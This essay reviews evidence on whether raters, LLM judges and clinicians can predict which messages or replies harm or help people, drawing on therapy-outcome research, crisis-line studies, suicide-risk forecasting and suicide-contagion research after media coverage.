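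People generally believe that undesirable media influence others more than themselves. Douglas and Sutton (2004), in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?*, checked this belief against measured attitudes in three studies. Participants underestimated how much their own attitudes had changed, or would have, but did not overestimate the change in other people's. So outsiders may be less prone to exaggerate harm than is usually assumed, and a user who insists that a chatbot had no influence on her may be wrong.

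### Political professionals

Professional experience may not help people predict which messages persuade. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) compared the results of survey experiments with forecasts by practitioners from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the study covered 172 messages on 21 political issues, and the practitioners predicted no better than the public.

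The practitioners predicted the messages' effects no better than members of the public did. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that neither group did much better than chance. Laypeople expected larger effects than the messages had, but once Broockman and colleagues allowed for this, the practitioners had no meaningful advantage. Even the most experienced practitioners and those who considered themselves experts on an issue did no better.

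One likely reason is that practitioners seldom find out whether they were right. A campaign may win despite its adverts, and a consultant who never runs an experiment can go on believing in a bad message for decades. Someone who scores chatbot replies gets even less feedback, because no one has received the reply. This result doesn't transfer directly to clinicians, who may have learned something useful from their own patients in a way that political consultants can't, but it does make professional standing a weak reason to trust a forecast.

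### Language models as forecasters

Language models seem to have a better record. In 2024 Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the answers of representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments, which had involved about 105,000 real participants. The correlation between the predicted and measured effects of 476 treatments was 0.85, and it was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the model's training data. GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters.

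This result is impressive, but the task was easier than the one O'Keefe's raters faced. When researchers pool 70 experiments, a model scores higher for distinguishing the kinds of treatment that have large effects from those that have none. O'Keefe's raters had to choose between two messages with the same aim. A developer deciding whether to keep the check-in reply or rewrite its second sentence faces the same kind of choice as those raters.

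Models do worse on interactions, which are effects that depend on who is reading or on the circumstances. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) used GPT-4 in place of the human participants in 154 published psychology experiments. It reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions. Most effects were larger with GPT-4 than in the original experiments, and GPT-4 often produced a significant effect where the human participants had shown none.

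The distinction matters because a harm score based on a user's profile is a prediction of how a reply's effect depends on the user. When the judge model used by Kempermann and colleagues lowered a reply's score from 5 to 3 after seeing the profile, the change implied that the reply would be worse for this user than for most people. A model could predict a reply's average effect exactly and still be unable to identify which 100 of 1,000 users the reply would hurt.

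The most direct tests of predicting individuals' answers use "digital twins", language models that are given a real person's answers to hundreds of questions and then answer new questions as that person. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Toubia and colleagues, 2025) compared twins with the people they imitated in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. On average, the twins' answers correlated with the people's at about 0.2.

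The twins' answers also varied less than the people's did, and they were more accurate for educated, well-off and politically moderate participants. Both findings are a problem for predicting harm, which mostly involves unusual reactions in people who are badly off. The twins also had far more information than the 14 facts in one of Kempermann's profiles. Newer models may do better than the ones in these studies, but they will still lack the same information about each person.

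### Carers who used a chatbot that the judge preferred

Two studies from 2026 compare scores for AI replies with the opinions of people who used the system. In *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers*, Garg, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot called Carebot for people aged 18 to 25 who look after a relative, partner or friend. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on 9,500 invented conversations written by another model, GLM 5.2.

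GLM 5.2 was also the main judge model. It compared Carebot's replies with the original Gemma's on 54 passages from interviews with real carers, judging each pair in both orders. It chose the same reply both times in 46 cases, and in 39 of those (85 per cent) it chose Carebot's. Human reviewers, who did not know which model had written which reply, also clearly preferred Carebot's replies and described them as warmer and less like a template.

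Ninety young people in India then used one chatbot or the other, 45 each, and filled in a questionnaire. They rated the original model 7.44 out of 10 on average and Carebot 7.38. Garg and colleagues tested nine outcomes, and only one difference remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests: 22 Carebot users found its replies too practical, compared with 6 users of the original. Users of the original more often complained that it was too emotional (21 against 10).

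Garg and colleagues offer four explanations for the mismatch:

1. The judges saw single replies to single messages, while the users judged whole conversations. A reply can be good in isolation and fail to build on what came before.
2. The main judge may have favoured its own style, since GLM 5.2 had written the training conversations. A second judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, split evenly at 14 to 14, but it discarded 26 pairs because its choice changed with the order.
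3. Observers and recipients may perceive empathy differently. In earlier research, clinicians who read answers to patients rated chatbots as more empathetic than doctors, while people who took part in conversations rated chatbots as less empathetic than human partners.
4. The test material resembled the training material. Users brought concerns of their own, which Carebot may have handled less well.

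The second explanation is convincing for the 85 per cent, but it can't account for the human reviewers. The third would matter most for harm scores, but this study can't separate it from the others.

The study's design may also explain the mismatch, because the judges saw two replies side by side while each user saw only one chatbot. If Carebot's replies were all very slightly better, a good judge would prefer nearly every one of them, but users' average ratings out of 10 would hardly differ. With 45 people in each group, the difference had to be at least about 0.6 standard deviations for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The similar ratings are therefore weak evidence that the judges were wrong. The complaint about practicality is better evidence that the scoring missed something, because no one had asked the judges or the reviewers about that balance.

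Even that finding is uncertain, because Garg and colleagues assigned people to a chatbot by time slot instead of at random. About seven in ten users of the original model had caring duties, compared with about half of Carebot's users, and people without them may have less use for practical advice on caring. Both chatbots also had instructions to give practical, concise help, and Carebot may simply have followed them more closely.

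One participant said that the original model had answered a disclosure of suicidal thoughts with helplines for the United States and Canada. A reviewer with a checklist would probably have credited the reply for including a crisis line, but the recipient could see at once that the numbers were no use. The researchers had not stored the conversations, so they couldn't check the participant's account.

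### Researchers whose satisfaction the models could not predict

The judge models in the second study had an easier task in some ways, because they had a good deal of information about the user. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that reads papers a researcher has chosen, infers the researcher's profile, proposes ways to tailor an answer to a question, and writes a report. The tool did well on a benchmark with synthetic users and judge models. Then 21 computer scientists each used it for 90 minutes with their own papers and questions, and talked through what they thought.

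They were satisfied with 73 per cent of what it produced. Their complaints about the rest included nine common faults that the original measures had missed. For example, profiles misused technical terms from someone's field, and proposed changes were so specific that they would have left out useful material.

Balepur and colleagues tested whether judge models could predict these reactions. For each kind of fault, they matched every output that a user disliked with two that the same user liked, one of them chosen for its similar style. Four judge models received the definition of the fault, six worked examples and the material the user had seen. None did better than always answering "liked", which is right two-thirds of the time.

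This doesn't quite mean that the models knew nothing. A judge that recognised 60 per cent of the disliked outputs and 70 per cent of the liked ones would have an accuracy of

(1 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.70) / 3 ≈ 0.67,

the same as the rule, although its answers would carry some information. The rule itself never finds a single fault. Balepur and colleagues also accept that another prompt, or a model trained on more feedback, might do better. But a developer who relied on these judges to find unhappy users would have had little success, even with the users' chosen papers to hand.

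Their survey of the field suggests that few developers would have noticed. Of 31 papers on personalisation at a leading conference in 2025, 17 used judge models and only two ran studies with the system's intended users.

### Carrying these results over to harm

Most of these studies measured persuasion or satisfaction in people who were not especially vulnerable. Some of the raters' difficulty comes from the material, because two competent adverts differ very little in their effects, and so do two polite research reports. A reply that encourages a suicidal user and one that tries to keep her safe differ far more, and the vaping trial suggests that raters do better when the difference is large. On this evidence, I would not expect clinicians to confuse the two replies, and no study here suggests that they do.

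When developers rank current models by score, they are mostly comparing competent replies, and the differences are often as small as those between two professional adverts. The track records of consultants, test audiences and judge models give no reason to think that a rater can reliably tell which of two decent replies will leave people better off.

Satisfaction is a poor measure of harm because a reader can like a reply that harms her. Suppose a third reply tells the woman who lost her job that her employer treated her disgracefully and that she owes it to herself to stop thinking about work for a while. She might give it 9 out of 10, put off working on her CV for two months and run out of money. The lay raters in the study by Chi and colleagues rated the replies that took the user's side about as helpful as the others. If Douglas and Sutton are right that people underestimate changes in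 their own attitudes, she may not notice that the reply influenced her.

Users' ratings therefore can't validate a harm score, even when the two agree. Garg and Balepur and their colleagues tested whether outsiders can predict a recipient's opinion, which the recipient can report within minutes. Later harm also depends on what the recipient does next and who is around her, so it should usually be harder to predict. There may be exceptions, since a wrong dose is easier to spot than a tone that someone will dislike.

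Researchers could test harm raters as O'Keefe tested ratings of adverts. They would record the raters' forecasts of which reply in each of many pairs is more harmful, then measure what each reply does to the people who receive it. About 300 pairs would give an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a rater who is right 58 per cent of the time from one who guesses. Each pair would need its own randomised comparison, with enough recipients to establish which reply was worse.

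## Clinical studies that compare ratings and forecasts with patients' outcomes

For decades, psychotherapy researchers have recorded therapy sessions, had trained experts score what the therapist did, and checked which patients improved. Other researchers ask clinicians to predict which patients will attempt suicide or get worse, and then follow up with the patients. This work resembles harm scoring more closely than studies of adverts do, because the patients are people in distress.

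### Expert scores for therapy sessions

Experts usually score a therapy session for adherence (how closely the therapist followed the techniques in the treatment manual) and competence (how skilfully the therapist used them). A yes-or-no checklist for chatbot replies mostly measures something like adherence, while an overall rating of how well a reply handles the user is closer to competence.

Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, pooled 36 studies and found almost no correlation between patients' outcomes and therapists' scores for adherence (0.02) or competence (0.07). Neither correlation differed significantly from zero. They suggested that adherence and competence may play little part in whether symptoms change. But the results varied a lot from study to study, and they warned readers to treat the averages with caution.

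A larger update by Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, covered 62 studies in which trained raters scored recordings or transcripts. Adherence was still not significantly correlated with outcome (0.06), but competence was (0.17, 95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.26). By the formula used earlier for pairs of adverts, a correlation of 0.17 means that when two patients' therapists have different competence scores, the patient with the higher-scoring therapist does better about 55 per cent of the time.

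Even a correlation of 0.17 may be too high, because patients of the same therapist tend to have similar outcomes and most of the studies ignored this. In the seven samples where researchers adjusted for this, the correlation for competence was 0.03. Perhaps the experts gave high marks to therapists whose patients did well for some other reason, such as the therapist's warmth. However, those samples had only 517 patients in total, and the interval (−0.15 to 0.21) includes 0.17. The adjustment may also remove part of what the experts were trying to measure, since some therapists are probably more skilled than others with all their patients.

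The scores seem to correlate more strongly with outcomes for some problems than for others. *Teacher Competence in Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy for Depression* notes a correlation of 0.28 between competence and outcome in the five depression studies that Webb and colleagues pooled. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, by Hillevi Bergvall and colleagues, cites a review of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) that found a correlation of 0.38 for depression. In therapy for children and adolescents, *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) found a small correlation for adherence, about 0.10, and no detectable correlation for competence.

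Power and colleagues think the true relationship could be stronger in ordinary clinics. Many of the studies they pooled used data from clinical trials, where therapists are trained and supervised to work in much the same way. If the therapists hardly differ, their scores can't predict much. This is reasonable, but the evidence from ordinary clinics gives it little support. Bergvall and colleagues studied routine care and found no evidence of a correlation for either score, according to HCPLive's *Study finds no link between therapist CBT skill and patient outcomes*. An earlier study by Branson and colleagues, with 43 CBT therapists and 1,247 patients, also found no overall relationship between competence and outcome.

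*The influence of therapy quality on outcomes* reports an exception at the extremes of Branson's data, where the most competent tenth of therapists had the best results and the least competent tenth had the worst. The experts may have been able to identify very good and very bad therapy but not rank the large majority in between. This fits the research on adverts, and if it is right, experts might also struggle to rank several competent chatbots.

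### Ratings of empathy and the alliance

Ratings of the relationship between therapist and client predict outcomes somewhat better. The therapeutic alliance is the extent to which the two agree on the goals and tasks of therapy and share a bond. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 samples with about 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome, so the alliance accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in how patients fare. *Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011) found a correlation of 0.31 between therapists' empathy and outcome, and *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) found 0.28 with more data.

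Flückiger's review and Elliott's 2011 review both separate the results by who did the rating:

| Rater | Correlation of alliance with outcome | Correlation of empathy with outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Client | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Outside observer | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Therapist | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Clients' ratings of the relationship predict outcomes best, but neither review found a statistically significant difference in how well clients' and observers' ratings predict them. An outsider who listens to a session and rates the relationship can apparently predict the outcome nearly as well as the client can. This is some of the best evidence that outside raters can detect something that matters to the recipient.

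These observers had an advantage over someone who scores a chatbot reply to a described user, because they could hear the client. On one widely used set of empathy scales, raters typically listened to two to five minutes of a session and judged whether the therapist's response added to what the client was expressing or detracted from it. If the client went quiet or changed the subject, the rater could consider that. Flückiger and colleagues stress that the alliance develops between two people, and that nobody can code a single response as the alliance. A rater who reads only the check-in reply has to guess whether the woman who lost her job would feel understood.

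The direction of cause is also uncertain. A patient who is already recovering may well feel warmer towards the therapist, which could explain why the alliance correlates more strongly with outcome when researchers measure it near the end of treatment (0.30) than in the first five sessions (0.22). But the early ratings do predict outcome, and in several studies that tracked patients from session to session, a change in a patient's alliance preceded a change in symptoms. Improvement probably strengthens the alliance and the alliance probably also helps patients improve, but the correlations don't show how large each effect is. They also don't rule out that some patients both get on well and recover well with any therapist.

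The alliance was a weaker predictor of outcomes closer to harm. It correlated at 0.28 with scores on the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire, but at only 0.17 with risk behaviour and 0.18 with dropping out of treatment. The type of patient may explain the difference, because almost all the studies that used those last two outcomes were of people with drug or alcohol problems, for whom the alliance predicts less in general.

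### Counting techniques

In an empathic reflection, the therapist tries to put the client's meaning or feeling into words. Training courses teach this as a basic skill, and many rubrics for chatbots reward something like it. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) pooled 43 samples with 2,710 clients. In most of the studies, observers coded whether or how often therapists used reflections, and the review did not account for how well they used them. The correlation between the use of reflections and effectiveness was about 0.02 overall, and 0.03 for outcomes after therapy.

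Some of this could be an artefact, because Elliott and colleagues entered a zero whenever a study reported only that a result was not significant. But the results were close to zero for simple and complex reflections, for novice and experienced therapists, and for immediate and later outcomes.

One of the review's examples suggests why counting reflections doesn't work. A therapist makes an ambitious guess about why a client feels like a failure. The client pauses, sighs heavily, falls silent for almost nine seconds, and then says no. An observer would count the guess as one more reflection. Elliott and colleagues argue that what matters is the timing, the delivery and whether the therapist adjusts when the client disagrees.

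Good helpers also adapt to the people they are helping, which can hide the benefit of a technique. If therapists use more reflections with clients who are struggling, and those clients tend to do worse, reflections could help every client and still show no correlation with outcome. *Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Empathy* provides some evidence that helpers adapt in this way, since counsellors in the helpline calls it analysed showed more empathy to callers at higher risk of suicide. Randomly assigning replies would avoid this problem, because the sender could not choose a reply to suit the recipient.

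Scores for whether a helper used a technique, such as reflections or adherence, predict almost nothing about patients' outcomes, while scores for how well the helper did it, such as empathy or competence, predict a little. The difference between adherence and competence isn't firmly established, since their intervals overlap. If the pattern is real, rubric designers face a trade-off between getting raters to agree and predicting outcomes. Raters of chatbot replies agree best on concrete questions, such as whether a reply suggests professional help, but such questions seem to predict outcomes least. Breaking "responds with empathy" into six yes-or-no items may therefore raise kappa but make the scores less predictive.

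Elliott's 2011 review also covered imagining how things look to somebody else, a skill that harm raters need. In studies of empathic accuracy, therapists fill in a personality scale or symptom list as they think the client would, and researchers compare the answers with the client's own. The therapists' accuracy correlated with outcome at only 0.08, which was not significant. However, there were only five such findings, and they show whether accurate therapists had better outcomes, not whether they could have predicted those outcomes.

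### Listening to crisis calls

A call to a crisis line is probably the closest human counterpart to a late-night conversation with a chatbot. The helper is usually a stranger with no records to consult, and the call may last less than an hour.

In *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*, Mishara and Daigle had researchers listen to 617 calls from suicidal people at two centres. The researchers sorted what 110 volunteers said into 20 categories and recorded how the callers changed. Callers became less depressed in 14 per cent of calls, and the suicidal crisis became less urgent in 27 per cent. In 68 per cent, the caller made an agreement with the volunteer, and follow-up data suggest that callers kept more than half of these agreements.

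When volunteers were fairly directive overall, callers' mood improved more if a larger share of the responses were non-directive, in the style of the psychologist Carl Rogers. This style was also associated with better results on urgency and agreements, but only among callers who were not regular users of the line. A rater who scored the volunteers' words without knowing whether the caller was a regular user would have missed that difference.

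*Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007) describes a later, much larger project, in which researchers silently monitored 2,611 calls to 14 centres in an American network. They found that the quality of help varied greatly from centre to centre. Mishara and colleagues then analysed the 1,431 calls from people in crisis. Callers improved more when the helper showed empathy and respect, was supportive, and worked through the problem with them. Active listening, a style built largely on reflecting what the caller says, was not significantly related to improvement. The pattern is the same as in psychotherapy, but a crisis call is much more like a chatbot conversation than a therapy session is.

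But the people who monitored the calls observed both the helper and the caller. A monitor who hears a caller calm down may give the helper a higher mark for empathy, and this alone could produce a correlation. A study could avoid this problem by having one group of raters score the helper's words with the caller's side removed, and having the callers themselves report how they feel. Those raters would be doing almost exactly the same task as someone who scores a chatbot reply.

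Other crisis-line researchers asked the callers themselves. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (2007), by Kalafat, Gould and colleagues, assessed 1,617 callers who were in crisis but not suicidal. Their distress and hopelessness fell during the call and kept falling over the next three weeks. In the second part of the project, Gould and colleagues found that suicidal callers also became less suicidal during their calls. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a recent review, found that all nine telephone studies it covered reported less distress afterwards.

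However, people tend to call at their worst moments, and many would have felt better an hour or a week later anyway. Only half of the callers in Part 1 took part in the follow-up, and they may have been doing better than the rest. Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner's *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* describes the research as limited and offering "initial support" for the lines, which seems about right. The studies do show that researchers can collect outcomes from people in crisis, both during the conversation and for weeks afterwards, which designers of chatbot tests often rule out.

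### Forecasts of suicide attempts

Rating how likely a response is to cause harm requires a forecast, and clinicians have a poor record of forecasting suicide. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) pooled 365 studies from fifty years of research. The individual risk factors that clinicians learn to look for, such as depression or earlier self-harm, predicted later suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance, and prediction had not improved over the fifty years. Jafari and colleagues, whose three psychiatrists disagreed widely about AI replies, cite a meta-analysis with similar findings on clinical judgment.

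*Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) compared clinicians' predictions with patients' own answers and their medical records. The study enrolled 2,000 adults who came to the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital in psychiatric distress, and analysed the 1,818 who completed the first survey. Before each patient left, the clinician in charge estimated the chance of a suicide attempt within one month and within six, in steps of 10 per cent, and noted any recent suicidal thoughts or attempts. The patient answered questions on a tablet for about 25 minutes, and the researchers calculated a risk score from the patient's medical records. Using later records and follow-up surveys, they estimated that 12.9 per cent of patients attempted suicide within one month and 22.0 per cent within six.

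The researchers trained models on each source, including the clinicians' answers, and tested them on patients whom the models had not seen. The results are areas under the curve (AUCs), where 0.5 is guessing:

| Source of the prediction | AUC, one month | AUC, six months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Medical records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Patient's own answers | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Patient's answers and records | 0.77 | 0.79 |
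| All three | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Nock and colleagues describe the clinicians' assessments as not much better than chance. This is fair at six months but a little harsh at one month, where the clinicians would rank a patient who went on to attempt suicide as higher risk than one who did not about two times in three. The more striking result is that adding the clinicians' judgments to the patients' own answers raised the AUC by only 0.01 at one month and not at all at six.

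Two features of the study may have put the clinicians at a disadvantage. They estimated how likely an attempt would be if the patient went untreated, but many patients presumably did get treatment. If a clinician correctly saw that a patient was in danger and arranged a hospital bed, and this prevented an attempt, the forecast would have looked wrong a month later. The researchers also learned of some attempts from the patients themselves. People who are open about suicidal thoughts on a tablet may also be more open about a later attempt, which would make predictions based on their answers look more accurate than they were.

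Even so, the patients' answers predicted outcomes much better at six months, and for one-month predictions a model with 20 of the questions plus the records did as well as one with all of them. Asking a person about suicidal thoughts was more informative than asking an expert who had just examined that person. Raters who score AI replies to described users can't question those users, because any answers would be invented too.

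### How many attempts a forecast misses

*Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm* (Woodford et al., 2019) shows what happens when someone has to act on a forecast, which an AUC doesn't. It pooled eight studies in which clinicians classed patients as high or low risk without help from any scale or model, after hospital treatment for self-harm or a psychiatric admission. Sensitivity was 31 per cent and specificity 85 per cent, so the clinicians flagged 31 per cent of the patients who later harmed themselves and 15 per cent of those who did not. Of the patients they flagged, 22 per cent went on to self-harm.

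Suppose that clinicians with this accuracy assess 10,000 patients like those in the emergency department, and that 13.6 per cent attempt suicide within a month, as in the group on which Nock and colleagues tested their models. Then

attempts = 10,000 × 0.136 = 1,360

flagged patients who attempt suicide = 1,360 × 0.31 ≈ 420

flagged patients who do not = 8,640 × 0.15 ≈ 1,300.

The clinicians flag about 1,720 people, and about one in four of them attempts suicide. They miss 940 of the 1,360 people who do.

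Nock and colleagues report how their 20-question model performed when it flagged the riskiest 28.7 per cent of patients. Its sensitivity was about 65 per cent, and the other figures imply a specificity of about 77 per cent. For the same 10,000 patients, the two sets of forecasts compare as follows:

| | Unaided clinicians | Model with records and 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 1,720 | 2,870 |
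| Flagged patients who attempt suicide | 420 | 880 |
| Flagged patients who do not | 1,300 | 1,990 |
| Patients who attempt suicide without a flag | 940 | 480 |

The model identifies twice as many of the people in danger as the clinicians do, but it also raises more false alarms. The comparison is approximate because the clinicians' figures come from studies of repeated self-harm, and because a stricter or looser threshold would change either column. Nock and colleagues consider their model accurate enough to guide treatment in this group.

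The same accuracy would be nearly useless for chatbot users in general. If 1 user in 10,000 attempts suicide in a given month, forecasters with the clinicians' sensitivity and specificity would flag 31 of the 100 people who attempt suicide among a million users, along with about 150,000 who don't. A judge model that rates the likelihood of suicide for ordinary users has the same problem, even with a carefully written rubric.

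### Therapists' forecasts for their own clients

Deterioration in therapy is much more common than suicide, and therapists see their clients every week, so it should be easier to predict. Hannan and colleagues (2005), in *A Lab Test and Algorithms for Identifying Clients at Risk for Treatment Failure*, asked therapists which of 550 clients would end treatment worse off than they began. The therapists knew that about 8 per cent of clients typically deteriorate, but they named only three people. Forty clients deteriorated, including one of the three.

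The therapists therefore missed 39 of the 40. Because they named so few people, the result is better evidence of their optimism than of their ability to tell clients apart. They might have done much better if asked to rank all 550 clients by risk. They were also predicting the failure of their own work, which few people like to do. An outsider who scores a chatbot's reply has no such stake and may even overestimate harm, since people rarely blame a safety rater for being too cautious.

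### From forecasts about patients to scores for replies

All these clinicians knew more than a harm rater does. They had met the patient, could ask questions, and in the emergency department could read the medical records. Jafari and colleagues argue that if clinicians struggle to agree about risk even with a patient's full history, nobody should expect raters of isolated text to agree closely. The same argument applies to accuracy, since clinicians who can't tell which of their patients will attempt suicide are unlikely to do better with a 14-fact profile of an invented person.

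Comparing two replies is a different task, though, and may be easier. Write a user's later distress as

distress = what the user brings + what the reply adds.

The first term includes her illness, her debts, her family and whatever happens to her next week. Forecasting which users will be in distress requires an estimate of that term, which is probably much larger than the second. A comparison of the CV reply with the check-in reply for the same woman doesn't require one, because the term is the same in both cases and cancels out. The failures of suicide prediction are therefore strong evidence against scores presented as estimates of how likely a user is to come to harm, but much weaker evidence against a judgment that one reply is worse than another.

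The cancellation isn't complete, because a reply's effect can depend on who reads it. A direct question about suicide might relieve one user and drive another away. To predict which will happen, a rater needs some of the knowledge about the user that clinicians have and raters of text lack. Clinicians can also be wrong about which treatment is better, as trials of some well-meant treatments have shown.

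The same equation also shows that the low correlations for therapists' competence don't necessarily mean the experts judged badly. Suppose that what the therapist does accounts for 5 per cent of the variation in outcomes and the patient's life accounts for the rest. Even if an expert judged the effect of the therapist's conduct perfectly, the scores would correlate with outcomes at only √0.05, or about 0.22, so 0.17 would be impressive. If conduct accounts for 20 per cent of the variation, the highest possible correlation is about 0.45, and 0.17 would be mediocre. Correlations between scores and outcomes can't distinguish poor judgment from conduct that makes little difference.

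## Population studies of suicide contagion

Researchers who study media coverage of suicide have tested something very like a harm score against deaths. Experts label features of an article as harmful or protective, and researchers count the suicides that follow its publication. The labels come from guidelines for journalists, such as not describing the method and saying where readers can get help, so they resemble the items in a chatbot rubric. Because newspapers reach whole cities, these studies can measure changes in suicides, which are far too rare to measure in a few thousand chatbot users.

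### The Werther effect

In 1774 Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero kills himself, and people blamed the novel for suicides across Europe. The sociologist Émile Durkheim argued in 1897 that some people do imitate suicides, but too few to affect a country's suicide rate. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) traces the first evidence against this view to 1974, when the sociologist David Phillips found that suicides rose after the *New York Times* published stories about suicide. Phillips called this the Werther effect. The Papageno effect is the opposite, a fall in suicidal thoughts or suicides after stories of people who overcame a crisis. It is named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who plans to kill himself until three boys talk him out of it.

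Domaradzki reviewed 98 original studies of traditional media. In 69 of them, suicides or suicide attempts rose after media stories. Another 16 found no effect, nine had mixed results, and four found a protective effect. This doesn't prove that the stories caused the deaths, as Domaradzki concludes, because counting studies gives a small study as much weight as a large one, and studies that find no effect are harder to publish.

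In 2020 Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and his colleagues pooled 31 studies. Suicides rose by 13 per cent after reports of celebrity suicides, and when the reports named the method, suicides by that method rose by 30 per cent. The second figure is better evidence that coverage matters, since there is no reason to expect a recession or a hard winter to increase suicides by the reported method in particular.

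### After the death of Robin Williams

The American actor Robin Williams died by suicide on 11 August 2014. In *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams*, Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes (2018) fitted a model to monthly American suicides from 1999 to July 2014 and used it to forecast 16,849 suicides from August to December 2014. There were 18,690, which is 1,841 or 10.9 per cent more than forecast. Fink and colleagues report the increase as 9.85 per cent, which is the excess divided by the actual number of suicides rather than by the forecast.

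The size of the excess depends on how the expected number of suicides is estimated. Phillips averaged the same month in the years before and after. For August 2014, his method gives an excess of 257, compared with 417 from Fink and colleagues' model. When they checked the model on the same months of 2013, it predicted the number of suicides well. However, suicides stayed near the top of the forecast range throughout 2015, so part of the excess may have had a more lasting cause than news coverage.

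Suicides by the method that newspapers had named rose by 32 per cent and suicides by all other methods by 3 per cent, as would be expected if people were imitating the reported death. The ages fit that explanation less well. People are thought to imitate those they identify with, and Williams was 63, but the largest rise was among people aged 12 to 19, at about 21 per cent above the forecast. Among people aged 60 and over, the rise was about 9 per cent.

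Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021), in *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, repeated the analysis for the same five months. They expected 1,949 suicides and counted 2,051, which was not a significant excess. They call their finding an outlier because similar studies found rises of roughly 10 per cent in the United States, Canada and Australia.

The two results are closer than "1,841 extra deaths" and "no significant excess" make them sound. The count in England and Wales was 102, or 5 per cent, above the forecast. If coverage had raised suicides by 10 per cent, the expected count would have been 2,144, which is 93 more than the actual count. The actual count was therefore about as close to a 10 per cent rise as to no rise.

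If the difference is real, the content of the coverage doesn't obviously explain it. Nobody scored the British coverage, but British journalists strongly criticised their colleagues at the time for sensational reports. Pitman and colleagues suggest two explanations that a rater would have missed by reading only the articles: Williams may have been less popular in Britain, where *Mrs Doubtfire* took $0.55 per head against $0.84 in the United States and Canada, and middle-aged men in Britain may have had better access to help.

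Canada is a better test, because researchers did score its newspapers. Carmichael and Whitley (2019), in *Media coverage of Robin Williams’ suicide in the United States*, compared 63 American articles with 66 Canadian ones:

| Feature of the article | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Goes into detail about the method | 46% | 24% |
| Romanticises the death | 27% | 14% |
| Tells readers how to get help | 11% | 27% |

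Suicides rose by about 10 per cent in both countries, though anyone relying on these scores would have predicted a smaller rise in Canada. Canadians also see American news, which may partly explain why the rises were similar. Another possible explanation is that the death of a much-loved actor causes most of the harm, however carefully journalists write about it.

The singer Kurt Cobain's death in 1994 is the usual counterexample. A study that counted deaths only around Seattle found that suicides there hardly changed. Fink and colleagues note that restrained reports and consistent prevention messages may have helped.

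### Testing the labels in Toronto

Comparing countries after one death can't separate the effects of different article features. A team in Toronto therefore collected 6,367 articles with a major focus on suicide from 13 publications between 2011 and 2014. Trained coders marked each article for features that Canadian guidelines treat as harmful or protective. For each article, the researchers compared Toronto's suicide count in the week starting at publication with the count in an earlier week.

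Toronto had 947 suicides in those four years, or about 4.5 a week. With numbers this small, chance alone would make two weeks equal about 13 per cent of the time. The later week would have more deaths about 43 per cent of the time and fewer deaths equally often. The table shows how some of the labels compare with that:

| Feature | Guideline label | Articles | More deaths followed | Fewer deaths followed |
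|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that suicide is inevitable | Harmful | 44 | 59% | 32% |
| Method in the headline | Harmful | 225 | 51% | 36% |
| Celebrity suicide | Harmful | 747 | 49% | 37% |
| Method described in detail | Harmful | 812 | 46% | 41% |
| "Suicide" in the headline | Harmful | 1,736 | 43% | 43% |
| Interview with the bereaved | Harmful | 1,199 | 42% | 46% |
| Single-cause explanation | Harmful | 941 | 41% | 45% |
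| Glorifies or romanticises suicide | Harmful | 47 | 34% | 53% |
| Alternatives to suicide | Protective | 1,194 | 42% | 42% |
| Message of hope | Protective | 282 | 42% | 42% |
| Unfavourable account of the dead person | Protective | 91 | 35% | 57% |

Articles with any of the first three labels were followed by more deaths, and these associations remained after the researchers adjusted for other features of the articles. Putting the word "suicide" in the headline made no difference, and the small difference for detailed descriptions of the method could easily be due to chance. Articles that gave a single cause for a suicide or interviewed the bereaved were followed by fewer deaths, the opposite of what was expected, but neither association remained after adjustment. Articles that glorified suicide also tended to come before falls in deaths, but there were too few of them to draw a conclusion.

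The protective labels did worse, and only one of them was clearly associated with fewer deaths. That label was an unfavourable account of the person who had died, which few people would want to recommend to journalists or build into a chatbot. Messages of hope, alternatives to suicide, lists of warning signs and stories of a crisis that ended well showed no clear association with fewer deaths. Contrary to expectation, slightly fewer deaths followed when there had been more articles about suicide.

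Some of the positive findings may also be due to chance. The researchers tested 35 harmful or protective features, each for both a rise and a fall in deaths. If the 70 tests were independent, chance would produce three or four significant results. There were about 18, so some of the associations seem to be real.

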